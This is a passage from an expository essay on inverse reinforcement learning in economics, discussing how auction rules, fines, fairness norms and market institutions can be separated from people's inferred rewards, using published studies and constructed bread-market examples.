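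The amount of data needed can also grow quickly. Their upper bound on it is proportional to the number of joint actions, and ten traders with three actions each have 59,049 possible joint actions in every state.

Even a modeller who had the right payoffs might not predict what happens after a reform, because the new game may have several equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on noise to leave only one, which requires enough noise. If $\sigma$ were 0.25 for both hunters, their example would have three equilibria, in which each hunter hunts stag about 3%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The payoffs are the same in all three, so the modeller needs something else to choose between them, such as the group's history or what people expect of one another.

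### Auctions

Auctions are a more hopeful case, because their written rules say exactly how bids turn into sales and payments. Take two bidders who each value a painting at some amount between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the rival bids half of what the painting is worth to him, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/5$. Someone who values the painting at $v$ can therefore expect to gain

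$$(v - b)\,\frac{b}{5}$$

which is largest when $b = v/2$. So bidding half one's value is the best response to a rival who does the same, and a bid of 3 reveals a value of 6.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. Bidding one's true value is then always best, and a bid of 3 reveals a value of 3. A modeller who assumed the wrong rule would be wrong about the bidder's wants by a factor of two. (The example uses standard auction theory and assumes that bidders care only about their expected gain.)

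Fu and colleagues tested this kind of inference on simulated auctions with four bidders, whose average valuations ranged from 1 to 2. Their method recovered the averages fairly accurately in first-price and second-price auctions, and in the generalised second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots.

They then tested whether a learned reward would still work against different opponents. After learning the reward from a first-price auction, they lowered the average valuations of the first bidder's three rivals by 1 each and measured how much the first bidder earned.

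| How the first bidder chose its bids | Payoff against the original rivals | Payoff against the weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Learned valuation, with the auction rule written in | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Learned neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copy of the original bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The model with the auction rule written in had to learn only one number, the bidder's average valuation, and it achieved 99% of the attainable payoff against the new rivals. The neural network had to learn both what the bidder values and how the auction rule works, and it achieved 79%. That was no better than copying the old bids, so learning a reward with the network gave no advantage. Copying did slightly better than the network, but its results varied a lot between runs, so the small difference is weak evidence that copying is better.

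This experiment directly supports keeping a trading institution out of the learned reward, but the setting was favourable because the simulated bidders had reached an equilibrium and their bids followed a simple formula that the modellers knew. People in a street market haggle, walk away and come back later, and nobody has written down the rules they follow.

### A reward for the whole market

Modelling every trader is often impossible, because the records contain only prices and volumes. Some researchers infer a reward for the market itself instead.

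The bread market shows how this can work. If $Q$ loaves go to the households that would pay most for them, those households would together pay up to $10Q - Q^2/20$. Baking the loaves costs the bakers $Q^2/20$. The difference is

$$10Q - \frac{Q^2}{10}$$

which is largest at 50 loaves, the number that actually sells. The town's bread market therefore behaves as if it were one agent with this reward, even though no one in the town is trying to get 50 loaves sold. Each household wants a cheap loaf, and each baker wants to sell at a profit.

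Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018), in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading*, apply a similar idea to stock markets. They start from the Black–Litterman model, which assumes that the portfolio held by the market as a whole is optimal and works backwards to the returns that investors must expect. Halperin and Feldshteyn extend this model to many periods. Their agent represents all traders combined, not a typical trader, and they identify it with a part of the market itself, which they call an "Invisible Hand". It acts like a risk-averse investor who makes imperfect decisions and whose trades move prices. From market data, they infer the agent's reward, including its risk aversion, and a number for how rational the market is.

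They offer the result as a practical tool. A trader could use it to judge whether a private signal adds anything to what market prices already reflect, and a regulator could use it to monitor an exchange. Neither use requires any real person to have the inferred reward, so it doesn't matter that the agent is fictitious.

Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, tried to infer the aims of particular classes of trader. They suspected that some classes operate over minutes and others over an hour, so they inferred a separate reward for each of four time scales between 5 and 60 minutes. The data covered 42 stocks on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in November 2012. They grouped periods into states by changes in price, trading volume, the gap between buying and selling quotes, and the balance of orders. They recorded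 the action as "buy" if prices rose on average and "sell" if prices fell.

The inferred rewards differed between time scales. States with a narrow gap between quotes looked unattractive, perhaps because they offer fewer chances of profit. But Hendricks and colleagues admit that the results are hard to explain without knowing the traders' true aims.

The way they assign actions adds to the difficulty. Every purchase is also a sale, so a rise in price doesn't show that traders as a whole were buying, let alone which class of trader was. Suppose half of the town's ovens break down, so the bakers supply $5p$ loaves. The price rises from 5 to 6.67 and sales fall from 50 to about 33. The town's action would be labelled "buy" because the price rose, although the town is eating a third less bread.

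If the ovens work but the bakers form a cartel to maximise their joint profit, they too charge 6.67 and sell about 33 loaves. The reward that describes the market is also the same in both cases:

$$10Q - 0.15\,Q^2$$

With the broken ovens, this is the combined gain of households and bakers. Under the cartel, it is the profit of the bakers alone. Someone who saw only prices and sales could not tell whose gain the market was maximising, and might conclude that the town had lost some of its taste for bread. Only the cartel is an institution that a competition authority could break up, and the inferred reward gives no hint that it exists. (These calculations are constructed illustrations, not results from either finance paper.)

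Even without a cartel, the market's reward describes people's wants poorly, because it measures them by willingness to pay. A household that would pay 8 for a loaf counts twice as much as one that would pay 4, even if the second is hungrier but has less money. Giving the poorer household more to spend would change the market's reward even if everyone wanted bread as much as before.

### Trade without a reward for trading

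A simulation of barter shows that agents can learn to trade without a taste for trading, so an observer can't conclude that people like trading just because they do it all day. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained software agents from scratch in a small world with apple and banana trees. They wanted to know what the environment must contain for agents to learn to produce, trade and consume.

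Half of the agents harvest apples easily but prefer bananas, and the other half harvest bananas easily but prefer apples. An agent gets a reward of 8 for eating its preferred fruit and 1 for eating the other. It loses 0.25 for each step it takes, 1 for each moment spent in water and 1 for each moment it goes hungry. It gets no reward for making an offer, completing an exchange or owning fruit.

The agents nevertheless learned to specialise. Apple farmers harvested mostly apples, traded them and ate mostly bananas. An observer who recorded only the harvests might think they preferred apples. When the researchers made apple trees twice as common, the banana farmers gained most. They earned just under 2,000 an episode from eating apples, while the apple farmers earned just over 1,000 from eating bananas. If nearly all of that fruit came from trade, a banana bought about two apples.

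Johanson and colleagues report that production, consumption and prices mostly moved in the directions that supply and demand predict. Where fruit grew unevenly, different prices emerged in different places, and some agents learned to carry fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive. A modeller could therefore leave prices out of both the reward and the fitted dynamics, and let them arise from tastes, abilities and geography.

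The researchers designed the environment so that agents would benefit from trading. For example, they added a penalty for walking so that a better price would give agents a reason to harvest more. The results also come from software agents whose rewards the researchers chose, so they can show that trading doesn't prove a liking for trade, but not that people have no such liking.

The simulated world also has an institution, a property rule, built into its dynamics from the start. Agents post offers such as "one apple for two bananas", and when two nearby offers are compatible, the environment swaps the fruit in a single step. Agents cannot steal fruit or take it without giving what they offered in return. When the researchers replaced this mechanism with actions for dropping fruit or handing it over, the agents did not learn to trade, because giving fruit away brings no benefit until others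 have learned to give something back. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that people rely on conventions, norms and institutions such as private property to protect exchanges, and that their study leaves aside how those arise.

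## Whether people value markets and property rules for their own sake

The software agents in the barter simulation traded even though their designers gave them no reward for trading itself. Nobody designs people's rewards, so a modeller needs evidence that people care about part of an institution before putting that part in the reward.

That evidence is hard to interpret because someone can support a rule without valuing it for its own sake. A shopper who wants bread prices frozen during a shortage may think it wrong to profit from the shortage, or she may think that higher prices would leave poor families without bread and that a freeze would prevent this. The first view belongs in her reward and the second in her beliefs about the dynamics. If she learned that a freeze makes bakers bake less, she would have a reason to change her mind only if she held the second view.

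### A fine that increased lateness

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. From the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week, they dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the paper's weekly counts.

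| Weeks | Fine in the six centres | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | None | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | 10 shekels | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | 10 shekels | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | None | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it ended. If the fine had only made lateness more expensive, they should have fallen. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

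"A Fine Is a Price" offers two main explanations. In the first, parents are selfish and the fine gives them information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late had to worry about an unknown penalty, such as losing the child's place. Once the manager posted a fine, parents concluded that this was the worst she would do, and they kept believing it after the fine was removed. In IRL terms, their rewards stayed the same, but their beliefs about the dynamics changed.

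In the second explanation, parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service that they could buy without guilt. This is a change in the reward. To explain why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that once something has been for sale, it stays for sale. They conclude that their data can't refute either explanation.

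They do mention a second experiment that gives the norm explanation some support. Students received 60 shekels for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. These students had no obvious hidden penalty to learn about, so the tiny payment probably changed how they saw the task.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. Late pick-ups rose again in the centres with a fine, and were higher still after the fine ended. The increase was greater in families that had often been late before. This doesn't fit a simple version of the norm explanation very well, because the most punctual families presumably felt the most guilt about being late, and so should have changed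 most when the fine removed it. But the families that were often late may just have had more use for the extra time.

An online survey about a similar day-care centre did not find this effect. Respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fine was removed. This is weak evidence against the field results, because people may not know how they would react to a real fine.

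### Incentives and motives in fifty experiments

Economists usually assume that a person's response to an incentive doesn't depend on her other motives, and that the incentive doesn't change those motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption and test it against 50 economic experiments involving more than 26,000 people from 36 countries. Their term "social preferences" includes altruism, fairness, ethical commitments and the pleasure of helping.

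In their model, a person decides how much to contribute to a public project, and a subsidy $s$ rewards each unit she gives. Each extra unit is worth

$$\varphi + s + \lambda_0\,\big(1 + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{1}[s>0] + \lambda_m s\big)$$

to her, before subtracting what the unit costs. Here $\varphi$ is her own material benefit from the project and $\lambda_0$ is the strength of her social preferences when there is no subsidy. The other two parameters describe how the subsidy affects those preferences. The first, $\lambda_c$, is the effect of having any subsidy at all, and $\lambda_m$ is the effect of making it larger. If both are zero, the assumption holds. If they are negative, the incentive "crowds out" her other motives, and if they are positive, it "crowds in".

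An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) shows both kinds of crowding out. They had 192 German students contribute to a common fund. Purely selfish students would have given 25 units each, but the average was 37. With a high bonus for the top contributor, purely selfish students would have given 50, and the average was 53, so the excess over the selfish amount fell from 12 units to 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the effect of social preferences, and that crowding out made each increase in the bonus 26% less effective.

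Incentives can also strengthen other motives. Cardenas (2004) ran an experiment with Colombian villagers who shared a simulated natural resource. With no fine, they took 44% less than the amount that would have maximized each villager's own earnings. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish players would have taken under the same fine. About 31% of the experiments in the survey show crowding in. *The Devil is in the Details* (Kranton, 2017), a review of Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, reports his conclusion that policies can make incentives and social norms reinforce each other by taking these interactions into account.

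Bowles and Polanía-Reyes measure crowding by subtracting the effect an incentive should have on selfish people from the effect it actually has, and attributing the remainder to social preferences. IRL with a misspecified model similarly attributes whatever the dynamics fail to explain to the reward. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes set aside some cases that depend on beliefs, such as stiff tax penalties that lead people to think cheating is common. But 29% of the experiments fit an explanation in which the incentive reveals something about the person who chose it, for example that she is greedy or distrustful. People then help her less because of what they believe about her. To represent this, a modeller needs to include both a reward that depends on other people's intentions and the beliefs people form about those intentions.

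They also warn that their evidence comes from settings where people share or cooperate, and so have social motives that incentives can crowd out. It is weak evidence about shopping, so a modeller shouldn't assume that a fine for theft would make customers at a bread stall less honest.

### When a new rule changes the reward

If a new rule can also change what people want, as Hirschman suggested, predictions based on the old reward can fail even if the modeller inferred it perfectly. In an earlier version of their survey, Bowles and Polanía Reyes called their result a "preference-based analogue to the Lucas Critique".

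Suppose the bread stall has never had any enforcement, and the town introduces a fine with an expected cost of 1, then drops it. Buying is worth 3 throughout, and taking is worth 5 minus the expected fine and anything else that deters the shopper. Four shoppers differ in what else deters them and in how the fine affects that deterrent.

| What deters the shopper, apart from the fine | Takes bread before the fine | During | After |
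|---|---|---|---|
| A dislike of 4, which the fine doesn't affect | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| A dislike of 4, which falls to 2 while the fine lasts | 11.4% | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| A dislike of 4, which falls to 2 permanently | 11.4% | 26.0% | 48.8% |
| Fear of an unknown penalty, which falls from 4 to 2 permanently | 11.4% | 26.0% | 48.8% |

The fine is a known addition to the payoffs, a kind of reform described earlier as easy to predict. Yet a modeller who knew the first three shoppers' rewards exactly would predict 4.5% for all of them and be right about only one. The last two behave identically in every phase, and they correspond to the two explanations of the day-care results. A baker who had never charged a fine could tell them apart by promising never to do anything worse than ask for his money. The promise would make the shopper who fears a penalty more willing to steal, but it wouldn't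 affect the one who dislikes stealing unless it changed her view of stealing.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish between the second and third shoppers with an example from their own lives. They eat more pasta in Italy than they did in their home countries. If they return to their old diet when they go home, their preferences were *state-dependent*: the surroundings brought out a different part of a fixed set of tastes. If they keep eating more pasta at home, their preferences were *endogenous*: living in Italy changed their tastes.

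A modeller can accommodate state-dependent preferences by adding the rule to the state. The shopper then has one reward function, with separate values for taking bread when there is a fine and when there is none. But records from before the fine provide no evidence about the first value, the same problem as with unpaid work in the token economy. The modeller has to estimate that value using data from somewhere else that had a fine, or assume it.

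Endogenous preferences require a larger change to the model. The shopper's tastes become part of the state, and the institution affects how they develop:

$$\theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, I_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t; \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ describes her tastes, $I$ is the institution, and $g$ is the process by which she learns new ones. Part of the reward now has dynamics of its own, and a modeller can no longer put the institution entirely on one side. Welfare also becomes ambiguous. If a reform makes people care less about honesty, they may be content with the result although their earlier selves would have hated it, and nothing in the formula determines whose judgement counts. (These translations into IRL are inferences.)

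### Fair and unfair prices

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about rules and prices directly, without inferring their views from behaviour. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and described actions a firm might take. About 100 to 150 people answered each question reported below.

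| What the firm does | Share who call it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Raises the price of lettuce by 30 cents because it paid 30 cents more | 21% |
| Keeps the price of a table the same when its costs fall by $20 | 47% |
| Auctions the last of a popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| Does the same, but gives the money to UNICEF | 21% |

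Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle of "dual entitlement". Customers are entitled to the price they are used to, and firms are entitled to their usual profit. A firm may raise its price to protect that profit, but not to take advantage of a shortage. The firm has no clear duty to pass on cost savings to customers.

Self-interest doesn't explain this well. A random sample contains far more customers than shopkeepers, yet most respondents accept the grocer passing on the whole increase in his costs. The two doll auctions differ only in who gets the money, which suggests that people don't object to auctions as such. Most respondents would presumably also accept an auction for a painting or a house, since Kahneman and colleagues argue that people accept auctions for goods with an active resale market.

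A modeller could represent dual entitlement by adding this term to a customer's reward for buying:

$$-\alpha\,\max\big(0,\; p - p_{\text{ref}} - \max(0,\; c - c_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the price and $c$ the seller's cost, "ref" marks the values that people are used to, and $\alpha$ is how much the customer minds an unfair increase. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the price of bread rises from 2 to 3. If flour has become more expensive by the same amount, the term is zero and a loaf is worth buying by a margin of 2. If the baker is exploiting a shortage, the margin is 1. A customer who either buys or leaves would buy on 88% of visits in the first case and 73% in the second, although she pays the same price for the same bread. (The formula and the numbers are illustrations.)

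The formula may be too sensitive to the size of the increase. Kahneman and colleagues also asked about a grocery chain that charged more in a town where it had no competitors. About as many people objected when prices were 5% higher as when they were 10% or 15% higher, so the presence of an unfair difference may matter more than its size.

It is less clear how much these attitudes affect what people do. In the telephone survey, 68% said that they would walk or drive five minutes further to avoid a chemist who raised prices while a competitor was closed, but they didn't have to act on it. In a laboratory experiment with real money, about three-quarters of the students chose to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than $12 with one who hadn't. Firms also seem to expect customers to act on their views. During a petrol shortage on the American west coast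 in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its customers and kept its prices steady, though no law required it to. Its confidential documents show that its managers wanted to appear fair, so a dislike of unfair pricing in the customers' rewards had become part of the dynamics that the company faced.

In *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of American adults the snow-shovel question in spring 2020, when Covid-19 had emptied many shelves. Fewer than half called the price increase unfair. Fewer than a fifth did when the product was hand sanitiser and the shop planned to spend the extra money on paid leave for its workers. Nearly everyone (97%) thought it fair to limit each customer to one bottle, but fewer than a fifth thought an auction was fair. The dislike of auctions therefore persisted across countries and decades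 more than the dislike of higher prices did. People also accepted moderate increases more readily after thinking about large ones, so a single survey percentage is a poor estimate of a fixed taste.

The reference price depends on the market. Kahneman and colleagues think that people accept a price as a reference because it is normal, whether or not it is just, and that terms that seem unfair at first can become the new reference. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, tested this in an experiment and found that buyers used to high market prices were more likely to see high prices as fair. In the formula, $p_{\text{ref}}$ follows the prices the institution has produced. A modeller who estimated "bread should cost 2" as a permanent taste would wrongly expect people to keep resenting a price of 3 for years.

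### Objections that depend on consequences

Some of the opposition to higher prices comes from what people expect them to do. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 3,782 Americans and 3,830 Canadians in 2021. Each respondent read about a product whose demand had suddenly risen, once with the company free to raise its price and once with a public authority capping it. Some descriptions also mentioned that higher prices might attract new suppliers or bring in stock from elsewhere, and that a cap would prevent this.

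The share of respondents who preferred to let the price rise was 20.7% without that information and 43.5% with it. The views of at least 22.8% of respondents therefore depended on the consequences they had in mind, and a modeller who put all the initial opposition into the reward would overstate how much people dislike price rises for their own sake.

Even so, 56.5% preferred a cap. Elias and colleagues conclude that a significant divide remains between ordinary moral views and standard economic reasoning, even when people know about the possible gains in efficiency. Those who supported caps mostly wrote that companies were exploiting their customers, which resembles the dual-entitlement principle. But some may have doubted that new suppliers would appear, or thought the gains too small, so 56.5% is an upper limit on the share of people who would want a cap whatever the consequences.

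In a follow-up, respondents could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to an organisation that campaigns against price controls. Supporters of price caps were 25% more likely to turn the money down. Their stated views therefore had some influence on a real choice, though refusing meant giving up only a dollar.

Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he gives the sale of kidneys as a leading example. Almost every country forbids it, while many allow two patients to exchange willing donors without payment. As with the doll auction, people seem to object to a particular use of money and not to the trade.

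*Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors, varying how many extra transplants the payments would make possible. Many respondents supported or opposed payment whatever the number, but about 18% would have switched to supporting it if enough additional patients received a kidney. Respondents objected most to patients paying donors directly, which they thought unfair to those who couldn't afford it. A single average dislike of payment would describe this population badly, because some people treat payment as forbidden and others weigh it against lives. For those who weigh it, the objection depends partly on who can afford to pay.

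### Votes as evidence

Voting for a rule doesn't prove that people want it, since they may have misjudged what it will do. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, had laboratory participants choose between two games. In one, selfish play left everybody worse off. The other imposed direct costs on the players but made cooperation the best choice for each of them, so they would end up with more. A majority voted against the better game. They underestimated how much the change would affect other people's behaviour, and the experimenters showed that this mistake influenced their votes.

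The bread market from the previous section shows how such a vote could mislead a modeller. At a price of 5, the bakers sell 50 loaves a day. Suppose the households vote on capping the price at 4. Someone who expects the bakers to keep supplying 50 loaves to the same customers thinks households will save 50 a day in total. But the bakers would supply only 40, and 60 households would want them. If chance decides who gets a loaf, the households' total gain from buying bread falls from 125 to 120.

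| | Expected, if supply stays the same | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Households that gain | 50 | 30 |
| Households that lose | 0 | 30 |
| Total effect on households | +50 | −5 |

A modeller who assumed that voters understood the market could explain a large vote for the cap only by giving households a taste for capped prices. This is the bread-stall mistake again, but here the error is in the voters' beliefs, so a correct model of the bakers wouldn't prevent it. (The example is constructed.)

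Voting may still affect how people respond to a rule. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman let participants vote on whether to change a game's payoffs to make cooperation easier to sustain. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and imposed a decision, so the researchers could separate the effect of choosing a rule from differences between people who voted for it and people who didn't. The same rule produced more cooperation when participants had chosen it by vote than when the computer had imposed it.

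This looks like evidence that people value having a say, but beliefs could also explain it. A player who has seen her group choose a cooperative rule may expect the others to cooperate, which makes cooperating in her own interest. The modeller can include the rule's origin in the state without deciding between these explanations, because a chosen rule and an imposed one would then be different states.

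### How markets shape wants

Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions influence the values and habits people learn, as well as their opportunities. If so, a modeller who compares two societies can't treat people's tastes as independent of their institutions.

In the best-known comparison, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran bargaining games in 15 societies, including hunter-gatherers and farmers. People made more equal offers to strangers in places where they bought more of their food instead of growing or gathering it. The researchers think that norms of fairness developed alongside trade. But the societies were not randomly assigned to markets, and fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade. People who often deal with strangers may also expect a stingy offer to be refused, which is a belief about the dynamics. The researchers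 addressed this last possibility by including a game in which the other player could not refuse.

Falk and Szech reported a less favourable effect of markets in *Morals and Markets* (2013). German participants could either take 10 euros and let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed, or refuse the money and save it. About 46% took the money when they decided alone. When they could bargain with a buyer over a price, more than 70% agreed to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less.

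Critics have questioned whether the market caused the difference. Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann argued that the two situations weren't comparable. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that traders faced the decision repeatedly, while those who decided alone faced it once. When people repeated the decision outside a market, they showed a similar decline in moral behaviour. Falk and Szech's result is therefore poor evidence that markets change people's values, and the drop they observed might not have lasted beyond the experiment.

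### Which parts belong in the reward

The case for including part of an institution in the reward is strongest for how people share the gains from a price change, and much weaker for the market mechanism that sets the price. The table lists a judgement on each part of an institution, based on the studies above.

| Part of the institution | Where to put it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
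| Who gains from a price increase | Reward, with past prices and the seller's costs in the state | Strong for people's judgements, moderate for their behaviour |
| Paying for particular things, such as kidneys | Reward for some people, beliefs about effects for others | Moderate, mostly from surveys |
| A fine or bonus | Dynamics, plus a possible change in the reward in either direction | Strong where people share or cooperate, weak for ordinary shopping |
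| Having a say in the rules | State, with a possible reward for being consulted | Moderate for the effect, weak for the reason |
| Free prices or price controls in general | Beliefs about effects first, then reward for what remains | Moderate |
| Lasting effects of markets on values | A process by which tastes change | Weak on cause and effect |

Property rules are missing because hardly any of these studies tested them. The closest test is a question from Kahneman and colleagues about a photocopying shop that pays its assistant $9 an hour when others have begun to hire at $7. Cutting her wage to $7 seemed unfair to 83% of respondents, but only 27% objected to paying a replacement $7 after she left. People seem to treat the existing wage as belonging to the person who earns it. The New York diplomats and the office bagels are still better evidence about respect for ownership itself than any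 survey here. They suggest that people dislike breaking rules or taking things without paying, though how much varies a great deal between people.

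## Gathering data that separates rules from wants

The New York diplomats and the office bagels suggest that many people respect a rule nobody enforces, but not how many of one baker's customers would. For that, a modeller needs evidence about those customers, and can look for it in four steps:

1. List the models that fit the existing records equally well.
2. Work out what each model predicts under various rule changes, and find a change on which they disagree.
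3. Collect data from people who live under that change, and drop the models that predicted wrongly.
4. If several models survive, report the range of their predictions.

### Halving the fine

At the bread stall, where the fine is 8, three models all predict that the shopper takes bread on 11.4% of visits. The table shows each model's prediction after each of three possible changes.

| Model | Price of bread rises from 2 to 3 | Fine falls from 8 to 4 | Enforcement ends |
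|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics only (50% chance of being caught, no dislike of taking) | 24.5% | 48.8% | 87.6% |
| Mixed (25% chance, dislike of 2) | 24.5% | 26.0% | 48.8% |
| Reward only (no chance, dislike of 4) | 24.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

Raising the price would more than double theft but reveal nothing about why people pay. Ending enforcement would best distinguish the models, but few towns would risk it for a test. Halving the fine is enough to tell them apart, because the three models predict about 49, 26 and 11 thefts in 100 visits, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than 10.

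The test also works where theft is too rare to study. If the fine is 18 and half of all thieves pay it, a shopper who fears only the fine takes bread about once in 1,150 visits. Halving the fine to 9 would raise her rate to 7.3% of visits, while a shopper who instead has an equally strong dislike of stealing would still take bread about once in 1,150.

Two fines give the modeller two equations. Let $F$ be the fine and $\hat q$ the shopper's own estimate of the chance of being caught. Under softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$,

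$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{take})}{\pi(\text{buy})} = 2 - \hat q F - d$$

Halving the fine from 8 to 4 raises the left-hand side by $4\hat q$, so the modeller can solve for $\hat q$ and then $d$. The estimate of the agent's dislike will be right even if she is quite wrong about the real chance of being caught, as long as she knows the new fine and her belief about the chance stays the same.

The shopper's estimate of her chance of being fined may change when the fine is cut. Suppose she fears only the fine, but takes the cut as a sign that the town is losing interest in theft, and lowers her estimate from 50% to 40%. She then takes bread on 58.7% of visits. A modeller who assumed that her estimate was constant would calculate it as 60% and her dislike of stealing as −0.8, as if she enjoyed it. If she never hears about the cut, she keeps taking bread on 11.4% of visits and looks like someone who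 cares only about the rule.

Cutting the fine could also lead a shopper who never feared it to conclude that theft is no longer so serious, and her dislike of theft might fall from 4 to 2. She would then take bread on 48.8% of visits, the same as the shopper who fears only the fine. Testing a third fine can sometimes distinguish them. With a fine of 6, the shopper who fears only the fine takes bread on 26.0% of visits, but one whose dislike drops to 2 after any cut takes it on 48.8%. If her dislike instead shrinks in proportion to the fine, no set of fines will distinguish the two.

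Restoring the old fine would help identify lasting changes in wants, since the fearful shopper would go back to 11.4%. In the Haifa day-care centres, parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, so it had a lasting effect, though it could have changed their beliefs rather than their wants.

### Learning from several sets of rules

When choices affect the future, as they do in the token economy, behaviour in one environment determines payoffs only up to one arbitrary number per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that data from a second environment can reduce this ambiguity to a single constant added to every payoff. The two environments must have sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, and people must want the same things in both.

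The token economy shows how this works. Under the old rules, the worker's behaviour implied

$$\text{work} = -3 + 10\,\text{rest} - 9\,\text{hold}$$

which fits both the reluctant worker and the willing one. Now suppose that the mint pays for only half of the days worked, at random. Repeating the calculation with the new dynamics changes the multipliers to 5.5 and 4.5, and the constant depends on how the worker responds.

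| Days without a token on which he works | Equation under the new rules | Only solution, with rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 72.6% | work = −3 + 5.5 rest − 4.5 hold | hold = 0, work = −3 |
| 92.9% | work = −0.75 + 5.5 rest − 4.5 hold | hold = −0.5, work = 1.5 |

Each new equation shares exactly one solution with the old one, so the modeller learns whether the man likes his job. Setting the reward for rest to 0 is harmless here because it only fixes the constant.

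The data also provide a check. The mint's unreliability doesn't affect what happens at the bakery, so the bread equation, buy = 10 + 10 hold − 9 rest, should come out the same from the old records and the new ones. If it doesn't, the worker's wants may have changed along with the rules, or some other assumption is wrong. (The whole example is constructed.)

This approach assumes that a day's work is equally unpleasant whether or not the mint pays for it. If the worker resents being cheated, unpaid work has a separate payoff that was not in the old records, so the second environment adds an unknown as well as an equation.

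How different must the dynamics be? *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. Let $F_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in the first environment, $\tilde F_a$ the one in the second, and $X$ the number of states. With the same discount factor in both, behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant if and only if

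$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta F_1 & I-\beta \tilde F_1\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta F_A & I-\beta \tilde F_A\end{pmatrix} = 2X-1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations the two environments supply. The token economy has two states, so it needs a rank of 3, which the unreliable mint provides. A levy on each day worked does not change the dynamics and gives a rank of 2, so the reluctant and the willing worker respond to it identically.

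Passing the test doesn't guarantee useful data. A mint that fails to pay for one day in a hundred also gives a rank of 3, but the two kinds of worker would then differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point in how often they work. Telling them apart would take well over 100,000 days of records. The paper warns that the rank is very sensitive to small errors when the modeller has only estimates of the transition probabilities, and offers a separate condition for that case.

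Some ambiguity remains however many environments a modeller observes. The same paper proves that behaviour can never determine the whole reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that people's actions don't affect. The paper mentions stock-market fluctuations; by inference, the price of bread is also exogenous for a shopper who can't influence it. If she feels miserable whenever bread is expensive, whether or not she buys any, the misery affects none of her choices. A modeller who wants to know whether people mind high prices as such needs to observe them where they can influence prices, for example when they vote on a price cap.

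Data from two environments may be enough to find good behaviour in a third, even if they don't identify the full reward. The paper also gives a condition for this. Restricting the reward to a few features, such as loaves and euros, makes it easier to identify, provided those features include everything people care about.

These results take the environments as given, but an experimenter might be able to choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes an agent, and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use a series of tasks to narrow down the reward. With enough freedom to choose, such a learner can recover the true reward to within a constant. A baker has much less freedom, but could charge different fines on different weekdays.

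### Reforms, borders and migrants

Most modellers can't change the law, so they have to use differences in rules that already exist. A reform gives data on the same people under two sets of rules, a border gives data on similar people under different rules, and migration gives data on people who keep their wants when they move to a new set of rules. In each case, unusual people or timing may make the comparison misleading. The examples below are invented.

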